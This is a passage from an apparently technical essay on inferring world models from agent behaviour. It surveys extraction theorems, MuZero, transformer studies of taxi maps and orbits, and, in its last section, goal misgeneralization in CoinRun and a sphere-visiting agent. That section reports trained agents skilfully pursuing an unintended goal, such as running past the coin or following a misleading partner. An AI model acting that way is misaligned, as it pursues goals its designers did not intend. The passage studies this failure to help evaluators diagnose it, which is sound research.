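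| The agent sees the whole state | Situations that look the same to the agent call for different actions |
| There is one environment, or the agent knows which one it is in | The agent does better after a few trial actions |
| Every state remains reachable | Some runs end for good, with a crash, a lost life or a deleted file |
| The transition probabilities stay the same | An action succeeds more often in early logs than in late ones |
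| Time doesn't matter | The task has a time limit or step budget, or training discounted later rewards |

Later theorems relax several of these conditions, though usually at the price of a new one.

### Goals at which the agent always fails

If an agent always fails at one diagnostic goal, its worst failure rate is 1 and the error bound becomes useless. Some estimates may still be accurate, because each transition probability is estimated from the two bets around the agent's switch, so failures on bets about Hall don't affect the estimates for Dock. But an evaluator who knows only the worst failure rate can't tell which estimates to trust.

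Near-total failure is hard to avoid on deep goals. Suppose one gear achieves a sub-goal with probability 0.9, but the cart always uses the other, which achieves it with probability 0.85. The cart's failure rate is 0.06 if it must succeed once, 0.50 if it must succeed twelve times in a row, and 0.90 if it must succeed forty times in a row. Lu and colleagues prove that, for any failure rate below 1, every imperfect agent whose choices depend only on the current state and the goal exceeds that rate on some sufficiently deep goal. This rules out a bound below 1 that holds at all depths, but the theorem of Richens and colleagues requires a bound only up to a chosen depth.

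The first repair is to use the average failure rate, as Nayebi does. The tests must then be informative, which they are not if the bets are nearly even or if the same answer is almost always right. If the better side of every bet wins with probability 0.52, an agent that always picks the worse side has a failure rate of only 0.08. Or suppose an evaluator asks an agent whether each of 500 commands will work, and 480 are certain to. An agent that always answers "yes" has an average failure rate of 0.04 without telling any two commands apart. For hidden states, Nayebi therefore requires a minimum share of tests in which the event's probability is well above one half, and a minimum share in which it is well below. An evaluator can check for both problems by scoring a constant answer and a coin toss on the same tests.

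Lu and colleagues offer a different repair, which certifies one transition at a time. The agent bets on whether a transition will happen exactly r times or exactly r + 1 times in a series of attempts. If its failure rate is at most δ, for some δ below one half, each choice implies a range for the transition probability. The procedure certifies the transition if the true probability lies within all the ranges. The evaluator must therefore already know the true probability, or have a good estimate from a simulator or logs. The procedure can test whether the agent's choices reflect that probability, but it can't be used to discover it.

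Lu and colleagues make no claim about transitions that fail this check, because bad planning can produce the same choices as a wrong model. Fitting a model to the agent's behaviour doesn't show which one is responsible. They prove that if an agent does badly on a set of goals, one can construct a false environment in which the same policy would do well. An observer who assumed the agent was competent could therefore fit a model that explains its choices but misdescribes the world.

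### The coin-flip agent

Suppose the cart tosses a coin to choose between "at most k" and "more than k", then does everything else perfectly. The two bets' chances of winning add up to 1, so the cart wins half the time. The best possible chance is at most 1, so the cart's failure rate is never above 0.5, for any k and any number of attempts. The cart would toss the same coin in any warehouse, so its coin tosses contain no information about this warehouse.

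This can't happen with a cart that doesn't randomize, because on a lopsided bet it either picks the better side or fails almost completely. So in the earlier ten-attempt example, a failure rate of 0.5 was enough to place the estimate between 0.5 and 0.7. For agents that may randomize, Cifuentes has to require a failure rate below one half.

Below that limit, the agent must favour the better bet whenever its chance of winning exceeds

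1/2 + δ / (2(1 − δ))

With δ = 0.2, the threshold is 0.625. In the ten-attempt example, "more than 5" wins with probability 0.633, so the cart must favour it. "At most 6" wins with probability 0.618, so the cart may favour either bet. By k = 7 it must favour "at most", so the switch comes at 6 or 7. To find out which bet the cart favours, the observer has to ask each question many times from a fresh start, or read the action probabilities directly.

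Cifuentes notes that the limit of one half comes from offering two options. With more options, guessing would succeed less often. For instance, if the cart had to name the exact number of hits in ten attempts, its best answer would be six, which is right about a quarter of the time. A random guess among the eleven possible answers would be right one time in eleven, a failure rate of 0.64 relative to the best answer.

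An agent that chooses its first action at random may still have a perfect world model. A planner that deliberately randomizes its first action would look the same from outside as an agent with no model, so an evaluator who sees random first actions should look for other evidence before concluding that the agent has no world model.

### Hidden states

Suppose the cart's sensors are broken and it can't tell the three places apart. An evaluator offers it the usual bet on how often *fast* will lead from Dock to Shelf in ten attempts. Cifuentes proves that competence at such bets still determines the transition probability to within the same error bound as for an agent that can tell the places apart and may randomize.

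Random driving after the opening bet is already optimal, so the best possible chance of winning is the same for a blind cart as for a sighted one. The right bet therefore still depends only on the 0.6.

Cifuentes acknowledges that this result is odd. The blind cart can win its bet without finding out that it has won. It also could hardly have learned the 0.6 from its own experience, so someone would have had to supply the number. The theorem constrains the choices of a competent agent, regardless of how the agent got its information.

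The proof needs randomness. In one of Cifuentes's examples, two states look the same, but leaving the first requires action a and leaving the second requires action b. A rule without memory never gets through both if it always responds to the same observation with the same action, but it eventually does if it chooses actions at random.

The theorem fails if goals refer to observations instead of real states. If every state looks the same to the cart, any goal about what it sees has the same chance of success in every warehouse, so the cart can be optimal without any information about the table. Cifuentes leaves open which transitions an observer could recover in less extreme cases. For a real agent, the type of goal depends on what the grader examines. A cleaning robot graded by a separate inspection has a goal about the real room, but one graded through its own camera has a goal about observations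 and might achieve it with the lens covered.

Nayebi instead defines the world model in terms of observations, as whatever allows an agent to forecast what it would observe after any planned sequence of actions. Nayebi's Proposition 1 shows that even perfect answers to fair bets need not determine these forecasts. It relies on the earlier example of a coin tossed once before the agent starts.

The agent will see either all heads or all tails, so any event someone could bet on has probability 1, r, 1 − r or 0, where r is the chance of heads. If r is above one half, the best bet is "yes" exactly when the event includes "all heads". The answers are the same for every such r, so they don't reveal its value.

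Bets against lotteries fix this, but only for one forecast at a time. To recover a compact rule for updating forecasts, Nayebi also assumes that all the relevant forecasts are linear functions of a finite list of them. Nayebi expects this assumption to hold in restricted workflows that can be reset.

### Agents that must work out where they are

A hidden state may also stay fixed for a whole run. For example, the cart might be in one of two warehouses that look the same but have their gears connected differently. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, ask what an agent must store when it isn't told which environment it is in.

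Their first theorem concerns a state that both environments share, where an action that is good in one is bad in the other. Suppose every nearly optimal policy reaches this state at a certain time, no later than T, with probability at least ρ. Let g be the smallest loss from choosing a bad action there, and let γ be the discount factor, by which the agent multiplies the value of a reward for each step of delay. If the agent's expected total reward is always within

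½ × ρ × γ^T × g

of the best possible, for every goal and in both environments, then the contents of its memory at the shared state must differ statistically between the environments.

For example, if ρ = 0.8, T = 10, γ = 0.99 and g = 0.4, the limit is about 0.145. If the agent's shortfall is at most 0.05, someone who could read its memory at the shared state could identify the environment at least 83% of the time, assuming the two environments are equally likely beforehand. A later decision or a steeper discount weakens the guarantee, because a mistake there reduces the agent's discounted return by less.

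The separation may be only a single bit, such as "*fast* and *slow* are swapped today", which is far less than a transition table. Yamin and colleagues' second theorem shows that an observer can decode local transition probabilities from memory, but only if the memory is good enough to predict the values of a rich set of one-step probe goals. Those values are averages over the possible next states. The assumption is therefore close to the conclusion, which makes this theorem less surprising than the first.

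Yamin and colleagues tested both ideas in ForkWorld, a small grid where a corridor ends in a fork and the "up" and "down" actions are swapped in some runs. An agent without memory reached the correct end in only 19% of runs, below the 50% they calculate for guessing. Agents with memory succeeded in 75% to 88% of runs, and a memoryless agent given the environment's label succeeded every time. The theorem explains why the memoryless agent without the label couldn't solve the task in both environments. It scored below 50% because training failed, which they attribute to conflicting learning signals at the fork.

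When an agent first reached the fork, a simple classifier that read its internal activity could not identify the environment. On later visits, after the agent had tried one of the arms, the classifier was right 97% to 100% of the time for agents with memory and 50% of the time for the memoryless one. This supports the general idea, but it isn't quite a test of the theorem. The theorem compares the agent with the best policy for each environment, which takes the correct arm on the first visit. No agent has evidence about which arm is correct on that visit, so none can be close enough to optimal for the theorem to apply.

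ForkWorld also contains a rare case in which we can conclude that an agent lacks part of a world model. The memoryless agent receives only its position and its goal, so its network cannot represent which version of the controls is in force. A decoder trained on its internal activity predicted the result of its actions at the fork no better than always guessing the most common result. The agent's design and internal activity are much better evidence for this conclusion than its low score.

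### Irreversible actions, changing odds and deadlines

The proof by Richens and colleagues treats the number of hits in ten attempts as a binomial count, like the number of heads in ten tosses of a biased coin. Irreversible actions, changing odds and deadlines each break a different assumption behind that count.

The proof begins by showing that some rule gets the agent from any state to any other with probability 1, which lets Richens and colleagues drop every "return to Dock" from the calculation. They can't do this if the cart can get permanently stuck. Suppose half of all misses strand the cart, and the goal requires it to return to Dock after every attempt, including the tenth. In the runs where the cart never gets stuck, hits make up 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75 of the attempts. Even a perfect cart then switches bets at k = 8, so the procedure estimates a probability of 0.6 as 0.8. If hits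 and misses were equally likely to strand the cart, both bets' chances of success would shrink by the same fraction, and the cart would still switch at k = 6.

An evaluator who can restore the starting situation can often fix this violation, because the reset gives the agent a way back. Without a reset, bets against lotteries still work, because each needs only one attempt. Nayebi's coin example contains an irreversible step as well as a hidden state. Once the agent has seen the result, it cannot return to the start for another toss.

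The next step requires every attempt to have the same chance of success, so it fails when the dynamics change. If *fast* takes the cart from Dock to Shelf with probability 0.6 in the first five attempts and 0.2 in the last five, a perfect cart switches at k = 4. The resulting estimate, 0.4, is wrong for both periods. Adding the cause of the change to the state might restore fixed probabilities, but it can also make some states unreachable. If the cause is tyre wear, for example, the cart can't return to a state in which its tyres were less worn. Lottery bets avoid the problem because they don't require the odds to stay fixed.

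Deadlines and discounting break the assumption that the agent can take as long as it likes to return. Cifuentes warns that a time penalty might make the result for hidden states false, because random driving would no longer be optimal. Even with working sensors, a perfect agent's bets can give the wrong estimate. A discount factor of 0.95 affects an agent's choices in the same way as a 5% chance of the run ending permanently at each step. Suppose the way back to Dock takes 20 steps after a hit and one step after a miss. Hits then delay the cart so much that a perfect cart switches at k = 4, and the estimate is again 0.4 instead of 0.6.

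Discounting is not a problem if the evaluator can read the agent's Q-values. Letcher and colleagues assume discounting, and some of their results also cover continuous states, which the theorem of Richens and colleagues excludes. However, Letcher and colleagues' results apply only to agents that learn Q-values, require access to the agent's internals, and don't cover hidden states.

### A game player trained for one reward

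An agent that learned a video game by trial and error, with the score as its only reward, can play better than any human and still fail the first condition. An evaluator can tell this without measuring a failure rate, because the agent doesn't accept goals and so can't be offered a bet. Lost lives and discounting would cause further problems, but fixing them would not make the theorems apply, because even an optimal policy for a single goal puts no useful bound on any transition probability.

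If the agent learned Q-values, one reward is usually enough to recover a deterministic game with finitely many states, but a game's score may be an exception. In a maze that rewards only reaching the exit, all places at the same distance from the exit have the same value, so the Q-values don't show which of them an action leads to. Letcher and colleagues prove that adding a small random reward to each state almost certainly breaks such ties, but a developer would have to add these rewards before training.

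Learned Q-values are also approximate, and recovery is no longer guaranteed once their errors reach half the smallest gap between the values of two states. A large game has many situations of nearly equal value, so the errors might have to be very small. Letcher and colleagues haven't tested their method on very large finite environments.

If the game involves chance, one reward is usually not enough. Letcher and colleagues prove that in some environments with four or more states, even the Q-values of every policy at every discount factor don't determine the transitions when there is a single state-dependent reward function. But if each action has at most two possible results and the observer knows what they are, Q-values for one goal are generally enough. If the observer doesn't know the two results, Q-values for three goals are generally enough.

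None of this is evidence that the agent lacks a model, as the chess program shows.

### A language model with a benchmark score

Suppose a language-model agent fixes 70% of the faulty programs in a benchmark, as judged by hidden tests. Several of the theorems' conditions fail because the agent samples its outputs at random, sees only the files it opens, and can take only a limited number of steps. It may also have to infer a tool's version from a few commands, in which case its context acts as a memory of the kind that Yamin and colleagues study. Other features are more favourable. The hidden tests check the real program, and the evaluator can restore each task to its starting point, so a deleted file does no lasting harm.

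The more basic problem is that the tasks aren't diagnostic. "Fix this program" gives the agent no alternative to choose, so it makes the attempt whether its chance of success is 0.9 or 0.1. Even a score of 100% would not meet the conditions of the main theorem. It would show that the agent found edits that worked, but not how likely the agent thought they were to work, or what it would have expected from other edits.

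The evaluator could add lottery bets on whether each command will succeed, and include enough commands that are likely to fail. Nayebi allows the agent to report its choice separately from its actions, which suits a language model.

To calculate the agent's failure rate on these bets, however, the evaluator needs to know each command's true chance of success. They could estimate it by running the command many times from the same starting point, but then they could compare the result directly with the agent's estimate, without the theorem. In practice, the theorem mainly explains why the bets measure the right thing.

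## Finding where an agent's model stops being accurate

An evaluator who can rerun a command from the same starting point can check an agent's estimate directly, but only for the situations they think to test. Most records of success cover a small part of an environment, and at most they imply that the agent's estimates are accurate for that part. The agent may have only a partial world model, accurate for some states, actions or outcomes and not for others. The record rarely shows where the model stops being accurate.

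### An unvisited room

Suppose the warehouse has a fourth place, the Annex, and the cart has a third command, *turn*. At Hall, *turn* always takes the cart into the Annex. From there, every command sends it down a ramp, to Shelf with probability p and to Hall otherwise. In training, the cart always starts at Hall and must reach Shelf within two steps.

The usual route is *slow*, then *fast* if the cart slips back to Dock. It succeeds with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96, while the route through the Annex succeeds with probability p. If a perfect cart never enters the Annex, the observer learns only that p is at most 0.96. If the observer knows only that the cart's failure rate is at most 0.05, they can't conclude even that, because a cart that ignored a ramp that always works would have a failure rate of just 0.04.

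Carts A and B both plan with complete tables. Cart A's table gives the ramp a 0.95 chance of leading to Shelf, while cart B's gives it no chance. Both carts use *slow* at Hall and *fast* at Dock in every training run, so their logs look the same.

Then a fallen crate blocks the passage from Hall to Shelf, and both carts have accurate information about this. A cart that would have used the passage now stays at Hall. Cart A enters the Annex. Cart B uses *fast* to get back to Dock and tries from there, which works 30% of the time (0.5 × 0.6).

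| True chance that the ramp leads to Shelf | Failure rate of cart A | Failure rate of cart B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.83 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.68 |

One of the carts does badly in either case, and the observer could not have known which from anything in training. The cart's history might help, because a cart that drove at random early in training has probably been down the ramp and had a chance to learn where it leads.

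An agent that ignores a distinction does worse on tests that depend on it. Suppose an event has probability 0.75 in one situation and 0.25 in another, and an agent's memory is the same in both. Nayebi proves a general bound which implies that, in this case, the agent's average failure rate on bets about the event is at least 0.33.

### Rare events in familiar places

An agent may also not need to know about events that seldom happen in a place, even if it spends all its time there. Suppose *slow* jams at Hall once in a thousand uses. In the counting bets behind Theorem 1, the best bet for any series of up to 692 attempts is that *slow* will never jam, because the chance of no jam stays above one half. A cart whose table puts the chance of a jam at zero would therefore make the same bets about jams as a cart with the correct chance, at every depth up to 1,385. Over ten thousand uses, though,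 at least one jam is almost certain.

Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent may not have to learn some low-probability transitions if it is imperfect or its goals have limited depth.

A different bet can still reveal the difference between the two carts. If each can either bet on a jam or take a lottery ticket that wins once in two thousand draws, the cart with the correct jam rate bets on the jam, and the cart with a rate of zero takes the ticket. But the evaluator also needs to know the true rate, and would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing even one jam.

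### A guarantee for the actions an agent can use

Some agents perform certain actions reliably and the rest very badly. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) prove an extraction theorem for the actions performed reliably. They use affordances, where an affordance is a pair of a state and an action that has its intended result in that state. A robot hand next to a block can pick it up, so that state affords the action. A state where the hand is across the room does not, because the hand would close on air.

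The theorem covers agents that don't randomize and that are competent at goals built from afforded actions. On a typical goal, the agent's chance of success is within ζ of the best possible. (This is a difference between two chances, not a fraction like δ.) On any given goal, the agent may miss that standard with probability at most v, independently of how it does on other goals. An observer can then estimate the transition probabilities of the afforded actions, and for v below one half, the chance that an estimate is wrong by φ + ε or more is at most

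ρ^(nε) / (1 − ρ), where φ = ½ √((1 + ζ) / (n(1 − ζ))) and ρ = 2√(v(1 − v))

The observer again asks the agent to bet on "at most k" or "more than k" successes in n attempts. If the agent always met the standard, its answers would switch from one bet to the other near the true probability. Since some answers may be wrong, the observer picks the switch point that disagrees with the fewest of them. The estimate can be far off only if at least half the answers in a long run of thresholds are wrong, which is unlikely if the mistakes are independent.

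With n = 100, ζ = 0.1 and v = 0.05, φ is about 0.055 and ρ about 0.44. If ε is 0.05, the probability of an error above about 0.105 is under 3%. That result needs two corrections. The theorem calls n the depth of the goals, but in the proof n counts attempts, so these goals have depth 201. At depth 101, the error threshold for the same probability is about 0.18. The proof also limits the probability of too low an estimate and too high an estimate to 2.8% each, so the combined limit is 5.6%.

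The theorem doesn't cover actions outside the list of affordances. If the list leaves out *turn* at Hall, cart A and cart B both satisfy the theorem's conditions. The assumption that mistakes are independent is also doubtful, because an agent with a wrong number for the ramp will tend to get many bets about the ramp wrong. Real gaps in a model probably come in clusters like this, where the theorem is weakest.

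Using only part of a model can still be good engineering. Khetarpal and colleagues had a language model predict the results of moving blocks on a simulated table, and used those predictions to search for a plan. With three blocks and a budget of four simulations, a search over all actions never found a reward. A search restricted to actions that a language model had listed as possible needed 2.75 simulations on average to find one. These results come from only four random seeds and don't test the theorem. In another experiment, the search failed badly when the list of possible actions was wrong, even though a perfect simulator predicted the results.

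### Models that only have to predict value

A model can also be wrong in places the agent visits constantly, if the errors don't affect its rewards. Suppose the cart earns a point if its next move takes it to Shelf, and nothing after that move. From Dock, *fast* actually takes the cart to Shelf with probability 0.6 and to Hall with probability 0.3, and leaves it at Dock with probability 0.1. A model that gives Shelf 0.6 and Hall 0.4 still predicts the average reward exactly, because the cart earns nothing for ending up at either Hall or Dock.

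Researchers call such a model value equivalent, meaning it gives the right values for a certain set of policies even if its transition probabilities are wrong. A model that only has to evaluate the cart's current policy can have any numbers for gears that policy never uses. But to guarantee that planning finds the best policy, a model has to give the right values for every deterministic policy.

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested how far this accuracy extends in practice. MuZero, published in 2020, is a game-playing system that reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi. It learns a model that predicts rewards, values and its own choices, and uses that model to search through possible moves. The researchers trained 80 MuZero agents on three simpler games, Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Breakout, all without randomness. They then compared the rewards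 each agent's model predicted with the rewards the real game gave.

The model's predictions for the agent's own way of playing were almost exact over short stretches but got worse over longer ones. He and colleagues also tested the model on every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four in the other games. Its error tended to be larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models saved early in training were also poor at evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later.

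This limited what the agents could find by planning. MuZero normally concentrates its search on moves it is already likely to choose. When He and colleagues removed this bias and estimated positions by random play within the learned model, the search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it worked somewhat, but much less well than a search with the real rules. The usual bias toward familiar moves seems to help partly by keeping the search where the model is accurate, much as a list of affordances does.

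He and colleagues caution that other systems, especially those with additional training objectives, may behave differently. Their measure is also more lenient than checking transition probabilities, since a model could predict rewards correctly and still be wrong about where actions lead. The errors they found are good evidence that an agent can play well even if its model is inaccurate for other ways of playing.

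### A disputed map of Manhattan

MuZero has an explicit world model that researchers can run separately. Most language models don't, so researchers have to infer one from the text the network produces or from its internal activity. These two approaches have led to opposite conclusions about the same network.

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers on taxi rides through Manhattan. Each ride consisted of an origin, a destination and a series of turns such as "NW" or "E". The most accurate transformer, which was trained on random walks, chose a legal turn 99% of the time. But the street map the researchers reconstructed from its turns looked little like Manhattan. Its routes also got much worse when the researchers forced the taxi off course on three quarters of its moves.

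The training objective affects how coherent the implied map is. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that a transformer with a different objective produced a map visibly closer to the real one, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 connections. The transformer also handled detours better than the other networks tested.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, instead looked inside the network trained on random walks. They found a distinct pattern of activity for each intersection. For 99.6% of intersections, the pattern showed with at least 90% accuracy whether the taxi was there, and for 99.4% it implied exactly the right set of legal turns. They then inserted the pattern for one intersection, fed the network a turn, and checked which other patterns grew most. The correct next intersection's pattern grew most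 for 76.6% of streets and was among the top five for 93.3%.

They conclude that the network has an accurate map but sometimes loses track of the taxi's position on it. In the rides used to produce the tangled map, the origin and destination were typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in training. Some of these rides reached a point at least 60 moves from the start and still at least 20 from the destination. Such situations made up 0.1% of training and 5.4% of the test. In these situations, the internal signal for the taxi's true position became much weaker, and the signal for a wrong intersection could override it. The network made an illegal turn on 8.5% of these rides, and on 25.6% of rides with forced detours. Strengthening the correct signal or removing the interference made illegal turns much less likely.

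The original study also checked whether two routes to the same intersection allow the same continuations, as they should if the network has kept track of where it is. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 such pairs, including 94 that failed the test, and found that the network encoded the correct intersection at the end of both routes in every pair. The failures came from the long continuations. When they moved the destination further away without changing the two routes, the score fell from 0.983 to 0.167. The test also depends on a cutoff for how likely a continuation must be to count as allowed. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) proposes a check that uses adversarial sequences and needs no cutoff.

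The rebuttal is persuasive about why the network fails, but less persuasive about how good its map is. The 76.6% figure comes closest to measuring a world model in the sense used here, because it concerns where a turn leads, and it is the weakest of the results. A different method of reading out the next intersection was right 89.2% of the time. Still, a network with no coherent map could hardly have reached even 76.6%.

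The two studies also answer different questions. The map implied by the taxi's turns is more useful for predicting how it will drive on long, unfamiliar routes, since an illegal turn is an error whatever causes it. To estimate what a small repair could enable the taxi to do, it is better to look at the internal map. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that if an agent plans badly, reading its internal activity may reveal knowledge that doesn't show in its behaviour.

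The taxi network has similar internal patterns for intersections with the same legal turns, so when it confuses two of them, its next turn is usually still legal. A test that checks only whether turns are legal will miss most of these errors.

### Orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on ten million simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. This environment has no actions, so the network's predictions amount to an accurate model of the transitions it was tested on.

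The researchers then gave the network a little extra training to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force depends on the two masses and the distance between them. The network's predictions were poor, and the formula that best described them was different for each of five samples of solar systems. In three of the five formulas, distance had no effect. A comparison model with direct access to the masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

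Like the unvisited room, force was not part of the original task. A planet that orbits alone follows an ellipse, a path Kepler described decades before Newton explained it. A network can predict that path by continuing the curve, without calculating force.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, tested whether changes to training could get a network to represent force. The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens and learned only roughly which tokens were neighbours. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise to the past positions during training to make the network robust to its own small errors. They also varied how many past positions it could use.

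| Past positions available | How well internal activity encodes force (R²) | How well it encodes the shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

A simple approximation shows why two positions made such a difference. Over a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (Δt)² × acceleration

Acceleration is force divided by mass, so a network given only two positions has to work out something equivalent to the force. With a hundred positions, it can fit an ellipse instead. The networks given more positions were also more accurate when predicting further ahead, so choosing the network with the best forecasts would have meant choosing one that represented force less precisely.

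This shows that transformers can represent force, but it doesn't fully answer the original study. Liu and colleagues used one planet and a fixed strength of gravity, so their data did not include different masses. They looked for force in the networks' internal activity but did not test whether the networks could use it in new tasks. They acknowledge that their suggestion that a network with Newtonian forces would do better in unfamiliar situations is speculation.

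Vafa and colleagues also found harmless mistakes, like the taxi network's, in a network that had learned to predict Othello moves. When they trained it further to reproduce the board, it often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The network had recovered enough of the board for its original task of predicting moves.

### Mapping the error by region

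Experiments on human movement have measured how far learning extends beyond practice. In 2000, John Krakauer and colleagues had people reach for targets while watching a cursor that moved at an angle to their hand. After practising with one target, people could correct for the angle at other distances but not in other directions. Their correction carried over to other directions only after they had practised in several. When the experimenters instead changed how far the cursor moved for a given hand movement, practice with one target carried over to new distances and directions. How far from training learning remains useful depends on the kind of change, so it has to be measured for each one.

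For an artificial agent, the first step is to count how often each combination of state and action occurred in training, then start tests from the rarest ones. Sampling tests from ordinary use is inefficient. The situations where the taxi network most often lost track of its location made up 0.1% of its training, so a thousand tests drawn from the same distribution would include about one of them. Even if an agent passes all of a hundred tests in one region, its failure rate there could still be as high as 3%, at the 95% confidence level.

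Starting an agent somewhere new may not be enough, because it may go back to places it knows. The evaluator can block its usual routes, as the crate did in the warehouse. But this changes the environment, so the agent must be able to find out about the change. A cart with no information about the crate would keep trying the passage, and the evaluator would learn nothing about its estimate for the ramp. The evaluator can avoid this problem by setting a goal that requires the agent to go through the Annex, which leaves the environment unchanged.

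If the cart reached the goal through the Annex, the evaluator still wouldn't know what chance it assigned to the ramp leading to Shelf. The evaluator needs a diagnostic goal, such as a bet on whether more than five of ten trips down the ramp will end at Shelf. Cart A bets that they will, and cart B bets that they won't. Repeating the bet at every threshold for each transition gives estimates that the evaluator can compare with results from a simulator or repeated trials. If the ramp leads to Shelf only 5% of the time, part of the error map for cart A might look like this.

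| Place and command | Share of training steps | True chance that Shelf is next | Chance implied by cart A's bets | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall, *slow* | 91% | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Dock, *fast* | 9% | 0.60 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Hall, *fast* | 0% | 0.50 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Annex, any command | 0% | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.95 |

With ten trips, the bets can only imply multiples of 0.1, so cart A's 0.95 appears as 1.0. The cart starts every training run at Hall, but its number for *fast* there is wrong because it never needed that gear. An evaluator who mapped only places would have missed this error, so the evaluator should treat each action in each place as a separate region.

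When an agent makes a mistake at the end of a long trip, the taxi study suggests that the evaluator can also start it at that place and ask the same question. A correct answer this time suggests that the agent had lost track of its position. If the answer is still wrong, the number itself may be wrong, or the agent may have accurate numbers but be pursuing a different goal.

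## Telling a wrong goal from a wrong model

An agent can have an accurate world model and plan well with it in a new situation, yet pursue an unintended goal, because more than one goal would have earned a high reward in training. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. A wrong goal can produce the same behavior as a wrong model, and an evaluator who confuses them will choose the wrong repair, since better information about the environment doesn't correct a goal.

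### The moved coin

The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 generated levels with the coin always at the right-hand end. When tested on levels with the coin in a random place, the agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

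This was hard to see in the raw scores, because an agent that runs through a level often touches the coin by accident. A follow-up study, *CoinRun* (2023), trained an agent in the same way, and it collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent collected it in 55.50%, and the small difference could have come from the first agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the original experiment and also made the coin invisible, which barely changed the agent's score.

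When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became much more likely to go for it. Shah and colleagues found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could later find them anywhere in the level. These networks were small by today's standards, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the coin example to explain goal misgeneralization.

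### Wrong goals and plain incompetence

Shah and colleagues give a clear example of the difference between a wrong goal and a loss of skill. Their agent had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order. During training, a partner that knew the order often led the way, and the agent learned to follow the partner. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it lost its skill and got stuck near the top of the map. When they instead gave it a partner that always took a wrong order, it skilfully followed that partner from one penalty to the next and scored far worse than it would have by moving at random.

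By their definition, goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent's behaviour in a new situation fits some other goal instead of the intended one, even though the agent is capable of achieving the intended one. "Capable" means that a little extra training or a better prompt would be enough to get the agent to pursue the intended goal.

Langosco and colleagues instead ask whether an agent's path looks more like that of a goal-directed agent or a simple device. In a small grid world, they generated paths that led efficiently to where the goal used to be. Their method gave these paths a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorized route.

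However, they considered only devices that chose a move based on the type of square directly ahead. A list with one fixed move for every square, all leading to the old location, could produce the same efficient paths. The method therefore can't distinguish a goal from a sufficiently detailed habit, though it can distinguish purposeful movement from wandering.

### Three explanations for one run

An agent that runs past a coin might be pursuing the right-hand end of the level. It might instead be pursuing coins, but its model always places them at the end, so it doesn't register the one it passes. Langosco and colleagues mention that an agent might not recognize a coin in an unfamiliar place. Or the agent might have no model at all, only a habit of moving right and jumping when something is in the way. All three agents would have earned full reward in training.

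More observations of the same kind won't show whether an agent has the wrong goal or the wrong model. Lu and colleagues' result about false environments means that, for an agent that does badly, one can construct an environment in which the same behaviour would be good. An observer can therefore nearly always explain the behaviour by a wrong model, or by a wrong goal if the observer may choose any goal.

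Tests that change one thing at a time can help. The table shows the expected result for each kind of agent, assuming that any agent that plans does so well.

| Test | Pursues the right-hand end | Pursues coins, with a model that puts them at the end | Habit of moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set a different goal in the same level | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
| Swap the left and right controls, and let the agent find out | Adjusts and reaches the end | Adjusts and reaches the end | Runs the wrong way |
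| Offer a bet on where the coin is | Correct, or no better than chance | Bets on the end | No better than chance |
| Provide clear evidence of the coin's location | Still goes to the end | Goes to the coin | Still moves right |

The first two tests separate the habit from the two kinds of planning, and the last two separate the wrong model from the wrong goal. An evaluator needs at least one test from each pair.

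The CoinRun agent doesn't take a goal as input, so the first test would require some retraining. The evaluator could compare how quickly the agent and an untrained network learn to reach a new goal, such as a crate in the middle of the level. But fast learning would be weak evidence of a world model, because the agent could reuse its jumping reflexes. Failure would also be ambiguous, because an agent may have a partial world model that doesn't cover the new goal.

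Langosco and colleagues ran one experiment of the second type. They made the wall at the end of the level permeable, and the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. An agent pursuing the wall, or the spot beside it where coins used to be, should have stopped. The remaining explanations are that the agent had a goal of going as far right as possible or a habit of moving right, though an agent that expected a coin and hadn't seen one yet might also have kept going.

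The same network contained a critic, which estimates future reward. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, but the agent's actions carried it past that point. The presence of a coin made no discernible difference to the estimates. This mismatch between the critic and the agent's actions makes it hard to attribute one goal to the network. A habit seems the simplest explanation for the behaviour in CoinRun, especially as the network had no memory of earlier frames, but these studies did not include the tests that would confirm it.

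The sphere-visiting agent comes close to the fourth test. It could observe its own rewards, so it had clear evidence that its partner was leading it through the spheres in the wrong order, but it kept following. This suggests that the agent wasn't simply mistaken about the right order, though it isn't conclusive. The partner was never wrong in training, so the agent may never have learned to use its rewards as evidence about the partner.

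### Asking the agent, or reading its policy

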